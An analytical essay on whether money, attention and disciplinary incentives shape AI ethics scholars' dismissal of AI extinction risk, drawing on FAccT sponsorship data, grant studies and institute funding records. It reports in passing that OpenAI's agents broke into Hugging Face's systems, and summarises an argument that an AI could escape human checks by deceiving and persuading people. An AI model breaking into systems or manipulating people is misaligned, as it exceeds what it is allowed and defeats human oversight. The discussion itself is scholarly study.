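# Funding, attention and disciplinary incentives among academic AI ethics critics of existential risk

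## Who the critics are, and how an incentive can be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. "Catastrophic risk" is a wider term that also covers lesser disasters on a very large scale. Hundreds of experts, including the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that warned of extinction from AI, VentureBeat reported. Many scholars who study the social effects of AI reject that warning or play it down, and some add that the people who issue it stand to profit from it. The critics may also have something to gain, because research money, public attention, the standing of their discipline and good relations with technology companies may all depend on what they say about existential risk.

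The dispute is between two young fields. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, much of it motivated by catastrophic risk. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, and it draws on computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date both as organised fields to the mid-2010s. AI safety began with "alignment", the problem of making a system do what people intend, and took much of its framing from the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI ethics grew out of older studies of technology in society and gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible harm. Its two main conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Häggström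 (2024), a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, sees the difference as mostly one of emphasis in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, with safety researchers worrying about systems that could rival humanity for control and ethicists about current problems with bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use.

The critics come from several disciplines, and not all of them would call themselves AI ethicists. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, wrote *The AI Con* together and discussed it with 404 Media. They are blunter on their podcast, where in May 2026 they mocked Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI as part of his "descent into doomerism"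 (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*). Seth Lazar is a philosopher. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, helped build the field of machine learning. Legal scholars also work in AI ethics, often on who is liable when a system does harm. Researchers at companies make similar arguments, and news stories quote them next to the academics, so readers can easily mistake industry researchers for academics.

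### Four positions

"Critic of existential risk" covers at least four positions. They call for different evidence, and an incentive that rewards one may not reward the others.

Some critics consider the risk negligible. Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, responded to the 2023 statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay written with Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". They argue that one species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that AI currently does none of these because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. To do without people, they say, an AI would need an economy automated from the mine to the data centre, and every step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people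 could notice the danger and intervene.

Häggström disputes the premise that a machine needs robots to act, arguing that an AI could act through people by deceiving and persuading them. Richards and colleagues anticipated this reply and propose training people and building tools to counter the manipulation that exists today, much as companies now do against phishing. The two sides therefore disagree about whether defences built against present-day scams would work against a far more capable manipulator, and neither has evidence that settles it.

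Even this essay is milder than its title. It grants that extinction is not impossible, supports continuing some research on it, and objects to making it a global priority. Sara Hooker, an industry researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, said more flatly in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that "this isn't a credible risk". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a narrower claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He rejects extinction by 2030, which leaves later decades open, and accepts that AI carries many real risks.

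Lazar holds that **the risk is real but less urgent than present harms**. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They put a dilemma to the people who signed the 2023 statement. If the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they think the danger depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies should come first, since work on those can begin now. The dilemma does not cover somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent within ten years.

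This position depends on a forecast that can become outdated. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real*, an essay from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took the same position. It called for most effort to go to more urgent risks, partly on the ground that improvement in AI had slowed. Later systems have made that judgement out of date. News of faster progress should change the minds of critics who rank the risk low because it is distant, but not necessarily those who object to the companies.

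Gebru argues that talk of existential risk serves AI companies. On 1 October 2026, two days after several technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, she said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending the rules that should restrain it. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports her argument, made in an interview, that executives advertise their systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so as to avoid liability under existing law. She also thinks the claims of existential risk are overblown, but that is a separate belief, since a company can exploit a real danger.

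Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that employees' warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which threaten the companies' growth and planned stock market listings. This is evidence against the idea that worried employees are doing publicity work, but much weaker evidence against Gebru, who criticizes what executives ask of governments.

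**"I work on something else."** Yacine Jernite, a machine learning researcher at the company Hugging Face, comes close to this position. When the 2023 statement appeared, he was tempted to draft a counter-letter but decided against it. He told VentureBeat that he found it best to "just keep on working on the things that matter". He doesn't fit the position perfectly, because he works for a company and said in the same interview that the extinction narrative helps firms write their own rules. Clearer examples are seldom quoted, because reporters rarely call scholars who have no opinion to offer.

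In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engages with the other field and how much it combines the two fields' concerns. The two researchers then checked by hand every paper in a rare category and 100 of the rest. They agreed with the model only modestly until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. In the final scoring, 95.4% of papers were "disengaged". Only 1.48% of the ethics papers, roughly 26 of them, rejected the safety field's framing outright.

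Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot distinguish a refusal from a paper on loan algorithms that had no reason to mention extinction. A paper's silence also does not reveal what its author believes. The count shows that open dismissal is rare in the research literature. It appears mainly in interviews, essays and podcasts, where attention is part of the reward.

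Journalists often conflate these positions. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (30 September 2026) denies that AI is poised to wipe out humankind, argues that such warnings distract from data centres' environmental damage and from job losses, and concludes that the people behind the machines are the real worry. It cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on untestable assumptions. Yet he and his colleagues had also written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", a view that allows for a good deal more concern than the headline does.

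### What an incentive does to an argument, and to testimony

An incentive is any gain or loss that depends on what a scholar says or studies, whether or not it influences the scholar. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as a funder's goodwill, could bias professional judgement. Both terms describe a person's circumstances, and people in those circumstances often judge honestly. The Brookings essay has a clear but ordinary conflict of interest. It ends with a disclosure that Meta gives Brookings general, unrestricted money and an assurance that no donation influenced the findings. It also credits Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, with probably the best summary of the prospects for general intelligence. The citation doesn't show whether the conflict had any effect, since an author with no tie to Meta might well have cited such a prominent scientist.

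Money is only one of the incentives. Hooker told VentureBeat in 2023 that the few researchers who talked about existential threats at a large machine learning conference that spring felt marginalised there. In the same article, Jernite complained that the heavy attention to extinction put social pressure on people who study current risks. Both may have been right, since Hooker was describing a conference and Jernite was describing newspaper coverage.

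Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A vice president at Google, a company with an obvious interest in how the public sees AI, co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. That interest doesn't determine whether AI depends on human supply chains, as the essay claims, and a reader can check the claim by looking at mines, power stations and chip factories. The same applies to the other side. Big Technology observes that speaking out against AI companies can bring podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, and that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings". An incentive is still a good reason to check an argument for missing evidence, because an interested author may leave out what is inconvenient.

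Häggström's essay shows how easily a writer can turn to the causes of a belief before dealing with the arguments for it. He first argues that existential risk is real, then says that AI ethicists rarely explain why they disagree and that their explanations tend to fail. He goes on to suggest psychological causes, such as the habit of opening talks with a joke about science fiction, or a politics that sees every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He labels this part speculative. True beliefs can have such causes as readily as false ones, so this part depends entirely on his claim that the critics rarely offer good arguments, but Richards and colleagues did set out a detailed argument.

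Most readers, however, cannot check the arguments and have to decide how far to trust the person making them. For that decision, a stake does matter. Emily Bender, whom Philip Ball quotes in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which reporters believe industry insiders and label the critics as sceptics. Her complaint is about whose word counts, which can be roughly quantified.

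In a hypothetical example, a reader gives even odds that the risk is low or high, then hears a critic dismiss it. How far the dismissal should shift those odds depends on how much more likely the critic was to dismiss the risk if it is low than if it is high.

| | Critic with no stake | Critic with a strong stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissal if the risk is low | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of dismissal if the risk is high | 0.3 | 0.8 |
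| Ratio of the two | 3 | about 1.19 |
| Reader's confidence that the risk is low, starting from 50% | 75% | 54% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. Even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%, with a ratio of 3, and 1.19 to 1, or 54%, with a ratio of 1.19. The incentive therefore weakens the testimony but does not reverse it. If the critic would dismiss the risk equally often whether it was high or low, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the dismissal would provide no evidence. The ratio would fall below 1 only if the critic were more likely to deny a high risk than a low one, as someone hired to hide a danger might be.

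On the same figures, it would take six or seven independent dismissals by critics with a strong stake to provide as much evidence as one dismissal by a critic with no stake. Scholars who share a funder, a conference and a circle of friends seldom reach their views independently. A critic with a strong stake provides far more information by declining to dismiss the risk than by dismissing it. The chance that such a critic declines is 0.05 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is high, so declining raises the odds of a high risk fourfold, and the reader's confidence that the risk is low falls from 50% to 20%.

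All this depends on the 0.8, and nobody knows that number for real scholars. It also assumes a funding effect, meaning that the stake has altered what the critic says because money changes what people think or are willing to say. Funders can also create a selection effect by finding people who already hold a view and paying them to keep expressing it in public. These scholars would have said the same thing unpaid, so their testimony keeps its full weight, but the sample that reaches the reader is distorted. If fifty scholars out of a hundred dismiss a risk and a foundation gives ten of those fifty a press office, the public may hear ten honest people and come away with a false idea of the other ninety. Selection can also happen without a funder, since people who fear extinction tend to go into AI safety, leaving AI ethics to recruit from the rest.

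The people who warn of existential risk also have funders and careers, so the rule for discounting the critics' testimony applies to theirs too. Dietterich said in 2023 that organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety get their funding by convincing donors that the danger is real and present, though he did not question their sincerity.

### Three tests

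No test can read a motive. Three questions can still narrow the range of plausible values for that unknown number.

One test of an incentive is whether it rewards dismissing existential risk or only rewards working on present harms. A grant to audit hiring software rewards a choice of subject, since it pays the same amount whatever its holder thinks about extinction. Resources often influence what researchers study without changing what they believe. In a survey of 93 researchers by Bo and colleagues, specialists across disciplines agreed that studies with human participants were valuable, and named shortages of time, money and access to participants as the main obstacles to doing them. A book that promises to expose AI hype comes closer to rewarding dismissal, while a post at an institute for AI safety rewards treating catastrophic risk as a legitimate concern.

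The hard cases are those where two subjects compete for the same funding and attention. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that worry is unlimited but research funding and attention are not. If he is right, even someone who audits hiring software gains a little when the risk of extinction is taken less seriously. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or policy effort away from harms that AI causes now. Whether it is true is an empirical question, but a critic who believes it believes, in effect, that he or she has a stake in how seriously existential risk is taken.

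One test is **timing**, or whether a scholar held the view before receiving the money. A scholar who dismissed existential risk in print in 2019 and won a sympathetic foundation's grant in 2022 did not get the opinion from the grant. This is the most practical of the tests because dates are easy to find, but it has limits. Scholars can anticipate what funders like. There may also be a selection effect, in which funders choose scholars who already agree with them, so the money arrives after the view. And funding that had no part in forming an opinion may still help to preserve it, by giving the scholar a reason not to change their mind when the evidence changes. Money that comes before a view proves little as well, since a scholar may take a company's money, learn more about the subject and change position for good reasons.

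One test is to compare critics with similar scholars who lack the incentive. If both groups say the same thing, the incentive explains little. Dietterich disclosed his own interest when he described everyone else's. He said that researchers like him get money by persuading government agencies and companies that better AI software will bring benefits. He therefore gains when people have confidence in AI, while Bender and Hanna have a book and a podcast that depend on undermining that confidence. All three scorn the warnings of extinction, which might suggest that incentives play no part in their view.

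But people with opposite interests can both benefit from dismissing existential risk. Fear of AI threatens the research budgets that Dietterich described, and the claim that AI could end humanity is the largest piece of hype that Bender and Hanna could debunk. A proper comparison needs scholars of the same discipline and training who have no such stake and who formed their opinions independently. The essay by Richards and colleagues doesn't meet the requirement of independence. Three of its authors hold university posts in Montreal and one is an executive at Google, but all four signed the same text, so it is hard to count them as more than one independent opinion.

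## Technology company money at the FAccT conference and in universities

The AI ethics conference FAccT has published an unusually full account of its finances, so company money is easier to trace there than elsewhere in the field. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), Solon Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, worked out who had paid for the previous year's conference. The conference's executive committee commissioned the review after members argued about corporate sponsors, and asked them to consider, among other things, whether FAccT should take money only from foundations.

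### What the sponsors paid for

FAccT took in $775,000 in 2022. Sponsors gave $365,000, registration fees brought in $187,000, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind the conference, added a one-off $223,000. Companies supplied 71% of the sponsorship, or about a third of all income. DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI each gave $75,000, as did Luminate, a foundation, while Microsoft gave $5,000.

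That share is modest for computer science. Klaudia Jaźwińska's 2022 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, lists the sponsors of 25 leading conferences over three years. None of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences was a foundation or government science agency.

FAccT still needed the money. Barocas and Hildebrandt calculated that without sponsors the conference would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of its essential costs. Their figure seems $50,000 too high, because the essentials they list (the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and ACM's fee) add up to $336,500, not the $386,500 they give. The difference equals the budget for invited speakers, which they elsewhere call inessential. Fees therefore fell about $150,000 short of essential costs. ACM's one-off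 payment would have covered that in 2022, but the money was about to run out.

Thomas Dietterich, who has helped to run many machine learning conferences, commented under Jaźwińska's post that the ones he knew covered their core costs from registration fees and could continue without any corporate donations. Fees alone would not have been enough for FAccT in 2022. The largest optional items in its budget were travel and accessibility grants, at $190,000, and catering, at $130,000. If the sponsors left, the first people to stay away would probably be students, campaigners and scholars from poorer countries, who include some of the people most likely to criticise companies.

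FAccT's 72-member steering committee votes on contested sponsors. In 2022 it turned down Google and Meta but accepted DeepMind, which, like Google, is owned by Alphabet. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee would reject only companies that had recently attracted public controversy. (Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, in December 2020.) The vote shows that FAccT could refuse two of the richest firms in the industry, even though 18 committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor it. But the refusal had little effect on Alphabet, because DeepMind was still one of the four largest sponsors.

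### Six risks, and the rules against them

Barocas and Hildebrandt identify six risks in taking a sponsor's money, whether the sponsor is a company or a foundation. The table lists each risk with the relevant rule in FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* as of August 2026.

| Risk | How it would come about | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted research agenda | Researchers choose or frame questions to suit the sponsor | Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or committees |
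| Loss of research integrity | Researchers play down unfavourable results, and trust in research falls | Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names; authors disclose conflicts |
| Legitimacy for the sponsor | The public takes sponsorship as an endorsement | A statement that accepting money implies no endorsement |
| Absent participants | People stay away because they object to a sponsor | Committee members can object to a sponsor in advance |
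| Steered careers | Sponsors reach job-seekers before other employers do | No support for recruitment events, but sponsors who give $30,000 or more receive the contact details of attendees who agree to share them |
| Coercion | A conference that needs the money cannot refuse a demand | No limit on the share that one sponsor may give |

Most of these rules stop sponsors from giving researchers orders, but they do much less to stop a researcher from dropping an awkward question unprompted in the hope of a grant or a job. None of the six risks concerns what scholars say about extinction.

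Barocas and Hildebrandt nonetheless argue for continuing to take company money. They describe sponsorship as a kind of tax on the firms that contribute most to the problems the conference studies. They would prefer an actual tax, with independent public bodies distributing the proceeds, but think this is not politically feasible in many countries. They consider foundations a weaker alternative than they look, because many depend on fortunes made in industry and invest their endowments in the same companies. They add that a largely academic conference should probably not compete for foundation grants with civil society groups that have no other source of money. They also suggest that a sponsor may take more interest in research it has helped to fund, but concede that this could encourage companies to support only the conferences that suit them.

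Their argument is strongest as a comparison between funders. It is less convincing as a defence of sponsorship as a tax, because sponsors can withdraw at any time and receive benefits in return. A sponsor that gives $75,000 gets its logo on the website and at the venue, thanks from the stage and eight free registrations.

FAccT adopted some of the recommendations. It now states that it does not endorse its sponsors, and its organisers share the budget at a meeting during the conference and later on its Slack workspace. Barocas and Hildebrandt had wanted the budget posted publicly online, with the amount each sponsor gave. The published policy leaves out three of their other recommendations: that no sponsor give more than 20% of the total, that the conference set a quota for industry money, and that committee members not vote on companies that employ or fund them.

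The procedure has become looser in one respect. The steering committee used to vote on every new sponsor, but now it votes only if at least two members object. If more than half the committee votes, rejecting the sponsor takes a majority of those voting. If turnout is lower, the sponsor is accepted unless the executive committee votes to reject it.

Such rules still allow a great deal of company money. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adapted its sponsorship policy directly from FAccT's. ACL lists Alibaba Cloud, Meta, Apple and Baidu in the top two sponsor tiers for its 2026 conference. FAccT's own need for money has probably grown too. It received a record 985 full papers for its 2026 conference, 21% more than the 812 for the previous one (FAccT 2026).

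The members of the executive committee disclose their funding in statements that FAccT (2022) first published that April and has since updated. Three of the six list research money from technology companies, two others list past internships at such companies, and the sixth, the legal scholar Aziz Huq, reports no corporate or government funding. All six state that no employer or funder has ever instructed them on a committee decision. When Barocas and Hildebrandt wrote, the much larger steering committee voted on sponsors but had no such duty to disclose.

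One of the three with company grants is the philosopher Seth Lazar, who is also one of the conference's two sponsorship chairs. Since 2019 he has received research money from Google, OpenAI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. He also co-wrote the 2023 essay that ranked extinction below more urgent risks. His disclosure does not date each grant, so it is unclear whether any of the money came before the essay. His case is still hard to reconcile with a simple theory that scholars repeat what their funders say, since a scholar who did so with these funders would presumably put extinction first.

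### Research grants at four universities

Sponsorship is a small part of what companies spend on academics. An anonymous commenter on Jaźwińska's post called it negligible beside the cost of hiring researchers, and Barocas and Hildebrandt's brief excluded research grants. The figure on grants that critics of the industry cite most often comes from a five-year-old study.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had funded academics for decades while it sowed doubt about the dangers of smoking. They studied tenure-track research professors in computer science at four leading research universities: Toronto, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched each professor's website and CV for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies. They counted professors as working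 on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. They recorded professors whose pages held too little information as "unknown".

| Group | Direct company funding | No such funding listed | Unknown | Share of known cases | Range if every unknown is "no" or "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
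| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Of the 33 ethics faculty with known funding, 19 (58%) had taken company money, the same percentage as among AI faculty with known funding (48 of 83). Company grants were common throughout AI, so this result is no reason to single out ethicists. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, which makes the comparison less clean than one between separate populations. Funding was unknown for another 16 ethics faculty, so the true share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

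Abdalla and Abdalla also used a wider definition of a tie that included graduate fellowships and any past job or internship at one of the companies. Under that definition, 32 of 33 ethicists had a tie, compared with 75 of 85 AI faculty. If ethicists had ties at the same rate as AI faculty, about four of the 33 would have had none, and the study found one. A difference of three people is too small to support a claim about ethicists in particular.

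The count also excludes philosophers, sociologists and lawyers, who make up much of the field involved in this dispute. It treats a small award early in a career the same as a large current grant. The study does not record funding dates alongside publication dates, so it cannot be used for the test of timing. It also did not record anyone's views on extinction, and a computer scientist who had published a warning about it could well have been counted as an ethicist.

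Later accounts have overstated the numbers. Jaźwińska wrote that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. Her figure matches Abdalla and Abdalla's count of 125 out of 148 professors, but that count covers only four elite universities, excludes 119 professors whose funding was unknown, and includes old internships. Abdalla and Abdalla warned against generalising from such institutions to all academics.

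Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can distort research without anyone intending it, since faculty who need grants will adjust their proposals to what a company is likely to support. They did not accuse technology companies of a plot. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because litigation made their internal documents public, and no comparable archive exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla's data show how common the opportunity for such influence was, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors published.

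Dietterich thought Jaźwińska's post also lacked evidence that companies control the research agenda. He argued that on many technical questions, academics, companies and governments already want the same things, such as more reliable and explainable systems, so the question of control does not arise. But in research on power and the social effects of AI, he wrote, academics must act as a counterweight to the profit motive, and universities that accept company money must make clear that the company has no part in directing the work.

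### Corporate capture, and one audit in particular

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, use "corporate capture" to mean that an industry gains such a hold over the people who study it that their work ends up serving the industry. They argue that companies sponsor FAccT to certify their own commitment to ethics. The conference then publishes company-funded research alongside work by the companies' critics, under one name, which makes the field appear to agree when it does not.

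Their main evidence is a paper that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job applicants, paid a team at Northeastern University under Christo Wilson to audit its product against criteria the company set. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The auditors checked the software against a guideline in American employment law. Under the guideline, a selection method is suspect if the pass rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should. The software met the standard, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited". Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

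Young and colleagues suspect that nobody would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, but they cannot show this. Wilson's team disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit, and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. The stronger objection is that fairness in hiring has many competing definitions, and the company chose the one its software was designed to meet. Even an honest audit can be very good advertising when the test is that narrow. FAccT's reviewers may not have noticed this, because they did not know the authors' names and the conference did not yet require full disclosure of funding at the review stage.

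Young and two colleagues proposed a public registry of research funding across the field, more places for activists, and organised debates in which the conference's factions would have to disagree openly. They disclosed that Meg Young had recently been an intern at Microsoft Research and that all three knew the founder of a competitor to Pymetrics. Young now sits on FAccT's executive committee, which is some evidence against the claim that the conference shuts out criticism, though someone convinced that companies have captured the conference might call it co-option. Dudy, Simson and Long ran a large consultation on how the conference should govern itself. In *'Taking Stock at FAccT'* (2026), they describe their work as fostering a niche where critical scholars can voice their concerns freely.

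*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study of capture to appear at FAccT, raises the question of the field's own funding but hardly pursues it. It uses "academic capture" for an industry's influence over research through funding, sponsorship and partnerships. It names FAccT among the conferences that big technology companies sponsor, and asks the community to reflect on how capture affects "our own scholarship". However, its evidence consists of 100 news articles about the regulation of AI, in which it identifies 249 instances of 27 kinds of influence, from lobbying to the hiring of former officials. This evidence does not show how much company money reaches AI ethicists or how it affects their work, and for academic capture the paper still cites Abdalla and Abdalla.

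Applying the scheme also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35.

The scheme is even harder to apply to claims about extinction. Its category "hyping technologies" covers speculative claims about what a technology can do, which could include a company's warning of extinction. A company that dismisses the warning could fall under another category, playing down risks. Both companies may well be acting in their own interest, but if either statement counts as capture, the scheme cannot be used to predict which one a captured scholar would repeat.

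The acknowledgements list foundations, including MacArthur and Luminate, and no technology companies as funders of Birhane's laboratory, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

### Ethics researchers on Microsoft's payroll

A salary ties a scholar to a company more closely than a grant does. In 2023, seven of the 72 members of FAccT's steering committee worked at Microsoft, more than at any other company. They were among 18 members with ties to frequent sponsors. Barocas, Hanna Wallach, Jenn Wortman Vaughan and Alexandra Olteanu worked at Microsoft Research, and the other three held posts at both Microsoft and a university. Microsoft had paid only $5,000 towards the 2022 conference, about 1% of the sponsorship, so any influence it had came through its staff. The seven members' views on extinction cannot be inferred from their employer, and none of them should count as a critic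 of existential risk merely for working in AI ethics.

Barocas acknowledged his own conflict of interest in the review, where a passage on who should decide about sponsors includes the sentence "Solon is himself conflicted." His recommendations are better evidence of independence than this admission, because someone acting on an employer's behalf would be unlikely to make them. He and Hildebrandt proposed limiting each organisation to two members on the steering committee, which would have removed five of Microsoft's seven, and they named Microsoft as the worst case.

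Dietterich defended scholars in such posts more generally, suggesting that companies have hired so many professors that academically minded people may now be setting the research agenda there, with executives following. Something like this may be true of a laboratory in good times. But Abdalla and Abdalla cite press reports of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before working on certain topics. Gebru lost her post at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which were becoming central to the company's business. In both cases Google was concerned about research on its own technology, and neither case involved human extinction.

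### Which way the money pushes

Funding would give scholars an incentive to dismiss existential risk only if the funders wanted it dismissed. Young and colleagues list DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook among FAccT's sponsors in 2021. The heads of DeepMind and OpenAI signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI, while Yann LeCun, then at Facebook's parent company Meta, ridiculed such fears. A scholar who wanted to please all three companies would have done best to avoid the subject.

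Company money was as common among AI faculty in general as among ethicists, so it cannot easily explain why many ethicists view extinction differently from other AI researchers. Large differences in the size or terms of the grants might still explain it, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not measure those.

There is a better case that company money softens criticism of products. The Pymetrics audit is one example, and there is much more evidence from medicine. Young and colleagues cite reviews of drug trials which found that company-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor's product, even when their methods are sound, because researchers publish selectively and interpret results generously. Tobacco companies preferred to fund research on other causes of cancer, or on its basic biology, rather than on smoking. By analogy, a technology company would gain from funding any topic that draws attention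 away from its products. Extinction risk could serve that purpose until legislators begin to call for a pause, so funding research that treats fairness as an engineering problem looks safer for the company.

All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared the findings of ethicists who take company money with those of similar ethicists who do not. FAccT has also published fierce criticism of its sponsors, including papers by Young and colleagues and by Birhane and colleagues, so any softening cannot be general. If the effect exists, it should appear in how scholars judge a sponsor's software. Readers therefore have good reason to double-check a favourable audit of a company's product by a scholar it funds, but little reason to discount that scholar's views on extinction risk because of the grant.

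Hugging Face is different because its commercial interest favors one side. The company distributes open models, which anyone can download and run. No one can recall such a model after its release, so people who fear catastrophe often want limits on publishing the most capable ones, which would hurt Hugging Face's business. In September 2026, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. A pause in training large models would hurt Nvidia's business. Hugging Face's ethics staff therefore work for a company that would lose money if governments acted on the fear of extinction, and so would its future owner.

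Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite was already complaining in 2023 that talk of extinction serves AI companies, so he cannot have got that opinion from an owner who arrived three years later, although it already suited the business he worked for. The purchase could still make the opinion harder to abandon. On the other hand, Hugging Face has had its own experience of dangerous AI since OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Much of its staff's research also takes no side in the dispute. According to FAccT's published programme, a coalition from Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI used the 2026 conference to invite people to work on flawed evaluations of AI systems, which are a problem for anyone trying to measure either bias or catastrophic risk.

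## Three research institutes and their move to foundation funding

Some of the best-known critics of AI companies work outside universities, at small research institutes that depend on donations. These include the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, both in New York, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru set up after she left Google. An institute that loses its funders has to close, while a tenured professor who loses a grant still has a salary. If outside money affects what critics say about extinction, the effect should be easiest to find at these institutes.

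### Data & Society and AI Now

Data & Society's founder, danah boyd, was a Microsoft researcher who studied young people's use of social media. The Intercept reported in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that a Microsoft grant had funded the institute's start. Data & Society's own *Funder List* supports this, with only Microsoft Research and the Microsoft Corporation listed for 2013. By 2014 there were 13 donors, including the Ford, Gates and MacArthur foundations and the US government's National Science Foundation. Microsoft last appears in 2017. The list doesn't give the size of each gift, so it can't show how much the institute depended on Microsoft once the foundations began contributing.

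Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* put the MacArthur Foundation's first two grants to the Data & Society Research Institute at a combined $1.2 million. The foundation's own record, *Data & Society Research Institute*, gives $1.275 million for those two and lists 14 grants between 2014 and 2024, totaling $4.76 million. About $3.3 million of that was general support, which the institute could spend as it chose. The rest paid for particular projects, such as a study of wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies. None of the grant descriptions mentions human extinction.

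MacArthur's descriptions of Data & Society changed over the decade. In 2016 the foundation wrote that the institute took no particular position on the issues it studied and worked to ensure informed debate. By 2024 it wrote that the institute's research showed why AI systems "must be grounded in equity and human dignity". MacArthur may have drawn the institute towards advocacy, or both may have moved in that direction for their own reasons. Either way, the change concerned equality and rights, and strong views on those are compatible with almost any view about extinction.

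Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) concedes that relying on donors creates "risks to the integrity and independence of our work". The institute lists donations of more than $10,000, a few of them under "Anonymous", and publishes its tax returns and audited accounts. In *Our Supporters*, it also promises to refuse money that would interfere with its research. Outsiders can therefore identify nearly all of these donors, but they can't tell whether researchers held back projects that no donor would have wanted. Some company money remained in 2024, when the donors included a technology ethics laboratory that IBM set up with the University of Notre Dame.

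AI Now also had company connections from the start. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched it at New York University in November 2017, when Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. The Intercept reported that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had paid part of the institute's costs. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, also lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind as former donors in its profile *AI Now Institute*, citing AI Now's own website, though the profile gets the founding year wrong by a decade. The Intercept is the only source cited here for a separate gift from Google.

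Foundations also supported AI Now from the beginning. In 2017 Luminate, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $1.5 million over 44 months, according to Luminate's *The AI Now Institute*. That October the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a post studying how AI affects civil rights, a grant it recorded under *New York University*. Ford approved another $250,000 for policy research in August 2019. Without knowing the size of the company gifts, we can't tell whether companies or foundations mattered more in those years.

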